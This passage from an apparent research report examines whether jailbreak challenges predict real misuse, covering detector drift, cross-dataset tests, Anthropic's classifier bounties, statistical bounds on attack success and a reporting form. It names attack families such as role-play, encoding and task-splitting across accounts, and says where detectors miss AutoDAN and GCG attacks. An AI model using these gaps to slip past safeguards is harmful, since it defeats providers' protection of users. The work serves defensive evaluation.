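Another approach is to train a detector on one set of attacks and see how many it catches in another. *JailbreaksOverTime* does this with attacks and harmless requests from February to December 2023. The researchers trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

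They then retrained the detector every week, using its own classifications as labels so that nobody had to read the new prompts. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and the unchanged one caught 95.8%. These results suggest that detectors lose accuracy slowly and that a provider can keep them current with little effort.

The data may make this look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the roughly 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated. The researchers took 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a prompt-sharing website, and used each template's votes to estimate how often people would have used it on a given day. They then added a different harmful request to each copy. The same template can therefore appear in both the training month and later months, which makes the later attacks easier to recognise. Most of the other jailbreaks came from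 forum prompts that Shen and colleagues had collected, which the researchers relabelled by hand.

The detector did far worse on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attack methods that were absent from the data. Even the retrained detector caught only 10% of the AutoDAN attacks and 14% of the GCG attacks that got a harmful answer. A separate monitoring system caught 51% and 79%, respectively. It checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other harmful requests, and ignores the prompt's wording.

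The gap between these results is more useful to a challenge organiser than the slow decline over nine months, because a defence trained on a challenge's attacks may handle new versions of them well but still miss most attacks from a family that the rules excluded. However, *JailbreaksOverTime* doesn't identify any of its attacks as coming from a challenge, so it can't show how well a detector trained on challenge data would have detected real attacks.

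### Testing detectors on unfamiliar datasets

More recent work does include challenge data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 attacks and harmless prompts. He trained detectors that read a language model's internal activity, each time leaving out one dataset and testing the detector on it.

One dataset came from Mosscap, a game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. A detector trained partly on Mosscap caught 99.5% of the attacks in the game's test set. When Fomin left Mosscap out of the training data, the detector caught 79.4% of the game's attacks. The two figures come from different samples of attacks, so the 20-point gap is approximate. When Fomin left out LLMail-Inject, the email-assistant challenge, the detector caught 71.4% of that challenge's attacks.

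These results show that other datasets are incomplete preparation for a challenge, but an organiser needs to know how well a challenge prepares a defence for real attacks. The nearest result in Fomin's study concerns WildJailbreak, a dataset built from tactics that *WildTeaming at Scale* mined from users' chats. Trained on all the other datasets, including both challenges, the detector classified 78.6% of WildJailbreak's prompts correctly. About 91% of those prompts are attacks, so it must have caught between roughly 76% and 86% of the attacks. Because the training data included many other sources, the result can't show how much the challenges contributed. In addition, a language model wrote WildJailbreak's attacks, so they are only indirect evidence of what people do.

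Fomin also trained a program to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. A detector can therefore partly learn to recognise the style of a particular contest instead of the attack itself. For example, it could learn that prompts about passwords are usually malicious, which would help with Mosscap but not with fraud. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight, and none closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

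### The test that would settle most

The most informative test would need a provider that runs both a challenge and a live product. The provider would train a defence on the challenge's attacks, then score it on real attacks that arrived after the challenge closed. For comparison, it would train a second copy of the defence on the same number of older real attacks and leave a third copy unchanged.

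The results might look like these invented figures:

| Training data added | Later real attacks caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1% |
| Challenge attacks | 75% | 1% |
| Older real attacks | 85% | 1% |

Here the challenge attacks raise the detection rate by 15 percentage points and the older real attacks raise it by 25. The challenge would therefore be a useful but imperfect substitute for real data, with 60% of the benefit. If the challenge attacks had raised the rate by only one point, the provider would know that its challenge had little to do with the misuse its product faces, even if it had collected many successful jailbreaks.

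The last column needs a control set of harmless requests, because a defence can catch more attacks just by blocking more of everything. In Fomin's study, a ready-made detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports average false-alarm rates of 47% and 33% for two detectors tested on datasets they hadn't been trained on. The provider should therefore set all three copies to block the same small share of harmless requests before comparing them.

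The control set needs harmless prompts that resemble attacks as well as ordinary questions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks to test whether a detector reacts to the words alone. A provider could add fiction writers' role-play, encoded text from programmers, and requests from security professionals. These are the users a defence trained on contest attacks would be most likely to block by mistake.

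The real attacks should include some found by randomly auditing unflagged traffic, not only those that the old monitoring caught. The provider should also report results separately for attacks that reuse a template from the challenge and those that don't. A defence might catch 95% of the first group but only 40% of the second, and the combined figure wouldn't show the weakness.

Publishing the winning attacks can also confuse the result, because if offenders copy them, the challenge will seem to have predicted real misuse that it partly caused. To avoid this, the provider could run the test before publishing anything. Even then, the test would show only how the defence handles attacks aimed at an earlier version of the product. Attackers who met the new defence would change their methods, so the provider would have to repeat the test after deployment.

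### Early warning or unnecessary tricks?

The published evidence gives some support to the argument that contests reveal techniques before offenders find them. It also gives some support to the criticism that contests reward ingenuity offenders don't need.

Tensor Trust offers a modest example of early warning. Its players built attacks around two quirks of the model that other people had already described online. Toyer and colleagues believed that nobody had previously used one of these quirks for prompt injection. The players therefore found a harmful use for a known quirk, which is valuable to defenders. The study doesn't show whether offenders later used the quirk in the same way.

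The critics can point to Tensor Trust's finding that real products were easy to break, though this may not hold in 2026 because the leading models now have stronger defences than the products of 2023. *JailbreaksOverTime* also leaves automated attacks out of its main data, on the grounds that they are less common, cost more and require expertise. That is a plausible assumption about offenders, but the study doesn't test it.

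Whether contest attacks predict real misuse probably depends on how well the product is defended. Once the provider blocks the old methods, a fraudster has to find another method or another model. A contest on a heavily defended model is therefore more likely to give early warning of misuse than one on a weakly defended model, especially misuse by offenders who can't easily switch models. Techniques that exist only because of a contest's rules, such as attacks written without vowels, are unlikely to matter on either kind of model.

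Providers could test the claim that contests give early warning by recording when each technique first appears in a contest and when it first appears in real traffic. This comparison would tend to favour the contest, because the contest log records every attempt while monitoring misses some real attacks. Monitoring might first detect a technique in June, for example, when offenders had been using it since March. Providers would therefore need to search their older traffic for each contest technique before claiming that the contest had found it first.

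### How far software flaws are a guide

A related question in software security is how often different people find the same flaw. If they often do, a criminal would probably have found the flaws that friendly researchers report, so fixing them early prevents harm. If they rarely do, many reported flaws might never have been exploited.

Cuevas and colleagues discuss software bounties that received many duplicate reports, which suggests that hunters often find the same flaws independently. But these hunters were searching the same programs for the same rewards. Criminals have different aims and may look elsewhere, so hunters and criminals could find far fewer flaws in common.

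Duplicate attacks in a jailbreak challenge are hard to interpret. About 45% of the attacks in Tensor Trust repeated a text already in the data. Many of these repeats could be players reusing their own attacks or copying them from their account history, so they are not evidence that people discovered the same attack independently.

The analogy with software holds best for flaws that are easy to find, which an offender could probably find too. It works less well for deciding whether two people have made the same discovery. A software flaw is usually a specific mistake in a program, so an engineer can check whether two reports describe the same one. Whether two jailbreaks match depends on how finely the organiser classifies them. Participants in almost every contest will rediscover role-play as a general method, but very few will independently write the same paragraph.

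Fixing a jailbreak also tends to achieve less than fixing a software flaw, because a good patch removes the faulty code, while a model trained to refuse one prompt may still accept a variation of it. Early discovery is therefore less useful unless the provider can block the variations too. However, a jailbreak can work on models from several companies. An offender may discover it on a weaker model and use it on a stronger one, which makes rediscovery more likely than it would appear from studying a single product.

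A provider could measure the rediscovery rate directly by keeping some contest techniques unpublished and watching for them in its traffic. If 6 of 30 such techniques appeared within a year, the rate would be at least 20%, provided no participant leaked them. It could be higher, because monitoring would miss some uses. The provider could block the techniques in the meantime, since failed attempts would still show that somebody else had found them.

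## What a challenge result allows one to claim

When nobody breaks a system during a challenge, the organiser can claim that it resisted every attack the participants made. Readers usually want to know how likely the next attacker is to succeed, and the failed attacks only put an upper limit on that chance.

### The upper bound after zero successes

Suppose each participant has the same chance *p* of breaking the system, independently of the others. All *n* participants then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, so many failures in a row would be surprising. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce zero successes less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound, which solves

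*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

and so equals

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

There is a shortcut for large *n*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when *p* is small the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives *np* ≈ 3, or

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 article on medical statistics by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives an upper bound on the chance of success when every attempt so far has failed. After 100 failures the bound is about 3%. The true chance could be anywhere below that, including zero.

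None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's closed bounty found a universal jailbreak. The exact formula and the shortcut both give an upper bound of 1.6% on a participant's chance of finding one, so the result doesn't rule out a system that one participant in 62 would break.

In the open demo, one of the 339 participants Anthropic counted found a universal jailbreak. If the true chance in the bounty had also been 1 in 339, the probability of seeing no success among 183 people would have been

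*(1 − 1/339)^183 = 0.58*

The bounty would have ended without a universal jailbreak 58% of the time. Anthropic would have needed about 1,014 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The demo's rate is very uncertain too. With one success in 339, the 95% interval runs from 0.007% to 1.6%, entirely within the range consistent with the bounty's result. If each of the 522 people in the two exercises had been equally likely to produce the single success, it would have come from the demo 65% of the time. The counts alone are therefore almost no evidence that one system was harder to break than the other.

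The comparison changes somewhat if we count hours instead of people. The demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, there was about a 28% chance that the bounty's estimated 4,720 hours would produce none. That chance ranges from 13% to 42% across the 90% confidence interval for the bounty's hours.

### Why these figures are only a rough guide

The calculation assumes that participants succeed or fail independently, that they are similar, and that the system stays the same. Anthropic's two exercises don't meet these conditions.

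Participants' failures were probably related. Sharma and colleagues found that some people in the bounty used well-known templates such as "Do Anything Now". If the classifiers block a template, everyone who relies on it fails, and the tenth failure adds little evidence beyond the first. If the 183 people tried only as many different approaches as 50 independent attackers would, the upper bound would be 5.8%. The demo's universal jailbreak came from a team of two, whom Anthropic counted as one participant, so a participant in the demo was not always one person.

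The bounty's participants also varied widely in skill, and included university professors, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers. These differences don't invalidate an upper bound on the group's average chance of success, provided people work independently. But the average can be low even if one participant is very capable. Someone with a 90% chance of finding a universal jailbreak would still fail one time in ten, so the bounty's result can't rule out that such a person took part.

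A bound for one group also cannot be applied to another group that the organiser selected differently. The demo's success rate was 0.007% among all 13,960 people who tried it, rather than only the 339 who passed a question. At that rate, the bounty would have had an almost 99% chance of ending without a success.

The system probably changed as well, so the 1.6% bound applies only to the bounty's very strict prototype.

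The upper bound depends on what counts as a success, even when the organiser reports none. If Anthropic had counted the apparent universal jailbreak that it attributed to a deployment fault, the result would have been one success in 183, with an upper bound of 2.6%. A grader can also miss real successes. If it missed 20% of them, zero recorded successes among 183 people would give a bound of 2.0% instead of 1.6%.

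### Kaur's measure of evidence

An upper bound gives the range of success rates consistent with the result, but an organiser often has to make a decision, such as whether to release a model. Kaur measures how much a result should change the odds that the system is unsafe.

The measure compares two hypotheses: the risk is too high, or it is acceptable. Let *q₁* be the chance that a campaign would break the system if it were unsafe, and *q₀* the chance if it were acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a failed campaign is then

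*(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)*

The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Kaur expresses the strength of the evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds that the system is unsafe.

Suppose a red team would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, that failure is nine times as likely if the system is acceptable as if it is unsafe (a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1), which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the system is acceptable. An organiser who started at even odds should now put the chance that the system is unsafe at 10%.

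Now suppose the red team would also break 85% of acceptable systems. The ratio is then 0.1 ÷ 0.15, or two thirds, so the same failure lowers the chance that the system is unsafe only from 50% to 40%. Kaur's figures are illustrative, but they show that a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a test informative. The red team also has to succeed much more often against unsafe systems than against acceptable ones.

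| Chance of breaking an unsafe system (*q₁*) | Chance of breaking an acceptable system (*q₀*) | Evidence from one failed campaign | Chance that the system is unsafe, starting from 50% | Failed campaigns needed to cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% | 3 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% | 12 |
| 90% | 90% | None | 50% | No number is enough |

The last column follows Kaur's method for setting a standard of proof. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the organiser should release a model only when the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. If the odds start even, they must fall 100-fold.

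The second row can mislead because it covers only two hypotheses. Five failed campaigns would provide 2.92 bits, less than one failure in the first row. But five failures would occur about once in 13,000 times even if the system were acceptable by that definition. An organiser who sees this should suspect that neither hypothesis is right. The system may be much harder to break than either assumes, or the red team may not have tried.

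### One campaign, however many attempts

Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, so repeating the trial means starting over with a different person or a new random seed, and carrying nothing over from the first campaign. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar point about automated tests, where 100 replies from one run are not 100 repetitions of the experiment.

The chance that a random query would succeed is a poor guide to whether a determined campaign would. If each of the 569,000 queries in the bounty for Anthropic's two-stage classifier were an independent trial, the absence of a universal jailbreak would give an upper bound of about 5 successes per million queries. Yet *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges that experts outside the bounty did break that system.

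Treating each of the 183 participants in the earlier bounty as one campaign gives a more modest result. Suppose 1 participant in 339 would break an unsafe system and none would break an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio for 183 failures is then 0.58, or 0.78 bits of evidence that the system is acceptable. Someone with a prior belief of 50% that the system was unsafe should lower it to 37%.

### Testing whether the challenge could have found a break

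To estimate *q₁*, the organiser needs to run the same challenge on a positive control, a system known to be breakable. If participants can't break the control, their failure against the new system is weak evidence that it is safe. Kaur says developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against those models.

The organiser should randomly assign participants to the new system or the control without telling them which one they have, and keep the rules, questions, prizes and grader the same for both. If 18 of 20 people break the control, the estimate of *q₁* is 90%, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%. If *q₁* were actually 68% and *q₀* were 10%, a failed campaign would provide only 1.5 bits of evidence, less than half of the 3.17 bits in the earlier example.

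If only one of the 20 people broke the control, the challenge would be a poor test, because another 20 people would fail to break a new system that was just as easy to break about 36% of the time.

The control should be about as easy to break as the safest system that the organiser would still consider unacceptable. A model with no safeguards is too easy, because nearly everyone would succeed, including people who couldn't break a moderately weak defence. An old public model can also be too easy, because participants may copy a published jailbreak, which doesn't show that they could discover one for a new system. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so success against the control could overstate how well the procedure works on the real target.

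Estimating *q₀* is harder, because the organiser needs a system already known to be acceptable. If none exists, experts can agree on the highest plausible value of *q₀*. Using it gives a conservative estimate, since a failure provides less evidence as *q₀* approaches *q₁*.

Anthropic's later bounties are close to a positive control, because they show that the procedure could find universal jailbreaks in at least one system. Participants found four in the system with separate classifiers, after an average of 27 self-reported hours each.

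The comparison also shows that finding no universal jailbreaks in the later bounties proves little. The four jailbreaks took 695,000 queries in total, while participants sent only 198,000 to the production system. If that system had been equally easy to break, and discoveries had risen in proportion to queries, participants would still have found no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time. The same calculation gives about 4% for the two-stage system, which received 569,000 queries, so its result is better evidence of improvement. Neither comparison is controlled, because Anthropic changed four questions and the rewards between the bounties.

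### Clustered attempts

Some claims do concern individual attempts, such as the share of single messages that get a harmful answer. The upper bound then has to allow for clusters of attempts, such as those by one person, that tend to succeed or fail together. The earlier correction for this divides by the design effect, *1 + (m − 1)ρ*, where *m* is the average cluster size and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a cluster are.

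Suppose 100 participants each make ten attempts, all 1,000 fail, and the correlation between attempts by the same participant, *ρ*, is 0.1. Treating the attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.30% on the success rate. Accounting for the correlation gives a design effect of 1.9, which reduces the effective sample size to about 526 and raises the bound to 0.57%.

Kaur warns that this second figure is only an approximation, because the design effect describes how clustering affects the variance of an estimate, while the exact bound assumes a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between participants, suits the problem better and gives a bound of about 0.43% in this example. Since *ρ* can't be estimated from a challenge with no successes, the organiser has to take it from the positive control or an earlier challenge, and should report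 the bound for several values of *ρ*.

A claim about how often a model produces harmful responses needs a clear denominator. Kaur examines the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

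### Why failures in the challenge don't limit the real rate by themselves

Failed attacks in a challenge put no upper limit on the success rate of real attacks unless something links the two distributions of attacks. If 60% of real attacks arrive in uploaded files and all of them succeed, the real success rate is at least 60%, even if a million attacks typed into the challenge's chat box fail.

One possible link is a limit on how much more common any kind of attack is in real use. Suppose no kind is more than *c* times as common there as in the challenge, and attacks of each kind are no more successful in real use. Then

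*real success rate ≤ c × challenge success rate*

In the earlier reweighting example, task-splitting was seven times as common in the wild as in the challenge, the largest ratio of any family. If all 1,000 challenge attacks had failed, the upper bound on the success rate would have been 0.3% in the challenge and seven times that, 2.1%, for real attacks. If the challenge had excluded task-splitting, *c* would have had no finite value, and the organiser would have had to allow for every task-splitting attack succeeding.

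Both parts of the link need evidence. The reference sample can support the value of *c*, although that value may be too low if monitoring misses some attacks. Track records on similar systems can support the claim that participants are at least as good as real attackers.

To relate a claim about effort to real misuse, one must know how long real attackers will persist. A challenge can't measure this, so Clymer and colleagues' model of yearly harm requires a separate estimate of it.

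### A reporting form

The form below records what readers need to check a claim. In the invented example, a chatbot provider wants to know whether experienced jailbreakers can get its chatbot to help with fraud.

| Entry | Invented challenge |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Fewer than 5% of experienced jailbreakers could find a universal jailbreak within 20 hours |
| System | Release version with all classifiers, unchanged throughout; no account bans |
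| Rules | Chat and files; unlimited attempts; one account each; grades only at the end; success means usable answers to at least eight of ten fraud questions |
| Participants | People who had jailbroken at least one commercial model; equal pay for finishing, plus a prize for success |
| Unit | One person's whole campaign |
| Denominators | 412 applied and 150 started: 120 on the new system and 30 on the control, assigned at random |
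| Completed campaigns | 100 on the new system and 25 on the control; the other 25 people left early without success |
| Effort on the new system | 2,000 hours by those who finished and 110 by those who left; 61,000 attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak in 100 completed campaigns; 95% upper bound of 3.0% |
| Positive control | 15 of 25 people who finished broke last year's version |
| Grading | Two fraud specialists checked every answer from entries that passed at least six questions, and a random sample of the rest |
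| Mix of families | Role-play 45%, encoding 40%, task-splitting within one account 15% |
| Reference sample | 500 real campaigns, adjusted for missed attacks: role-play 50%, encoding 10%, splitting within one account 25%, splitting over several accounts 15% |
| Distance from the reference sample | Total variation distance of 0.30 |
| Families excluded | Splitting over several accounts |
| Claim supported | Among people like those who finished, fewer than 5% would find a universal jailbreak of this version within 20 hours using one account |
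| Claim not supported | Fewer than 5% of real campaigns succeed |

The result supports a narrower claim than the original one because the rules allowed only one account. That claim also assumes that the 20 people who abandoned the new system were no more likely to succeed than those who finished. If that is doubtful, the provider should follow up with them or report a wider range.

The provider can still calculate an upper limit for the success rate of real campaigns. Among the families it tested, splitting within one account has the largest ratio of real share to challenge share, at 25 ÷ 15, or 1.67. If real attackers are no better than the participants within each family, the tested families add at most 1.67 × 2.95%, or 4.9 percentage points, to the real success rate. Splitting over several accounts could add another 15 points, for a total of about 20%. Even a much larger challenge under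 the same rules would not reduce those 15 points, so the provider should spend the next part of its budget on testing attacks split over several accounts.

### How the form compares with published guidance

The AI Security Institute sets out a broader five-step process. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. A challenge provides evidence for the third step. The Institute also recommends asking outsiders to gather or assess that evidence, which would be especially useful for entries that depend on judgement, such as the grading and the reference sample.

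The AI Security Institute's plan covers more than a challenge usually tests, including access safeguards, which keep dangerous users out, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other defences effective over time. The invented provider let everyone keep their accounts, so its challenge form contains no evidence about bans. The Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a lightweight template for the whole assessment, and a completed challenge form could be attached to it.

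GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* asks for a separate report on each major deployment of a model, because the same model may have different safeguards in an app and on another company's platform. The provider would therefore need a second form for its API. GovAI also wants developers to report how often safeguards block harmless requests and how well a model performs once someone has bypassed them. Both figures belong alongside the challenge result, because without them a provider could improve its result by refusing more requests, or treat a jailbreak that ruins the model's answers as equal to one that leaves them intact.

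Kaur's template is more statistical. Its 22 entries include *q₁*, *q₀*, the clustering of results and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect, which the organiser must choose before seeing the results. Nguyen and colleagues put more weight on records that let someone repeat the work, including every prompt and reply in order, failed calls, and the grader's version and instructions. After a challenge about weapons, much of this would be too dangerous to publish, but an outside reviewer could check it in private.

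Developers can safely publish denominators even then, but they seldom do so in full. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how far the trials depended on one another.
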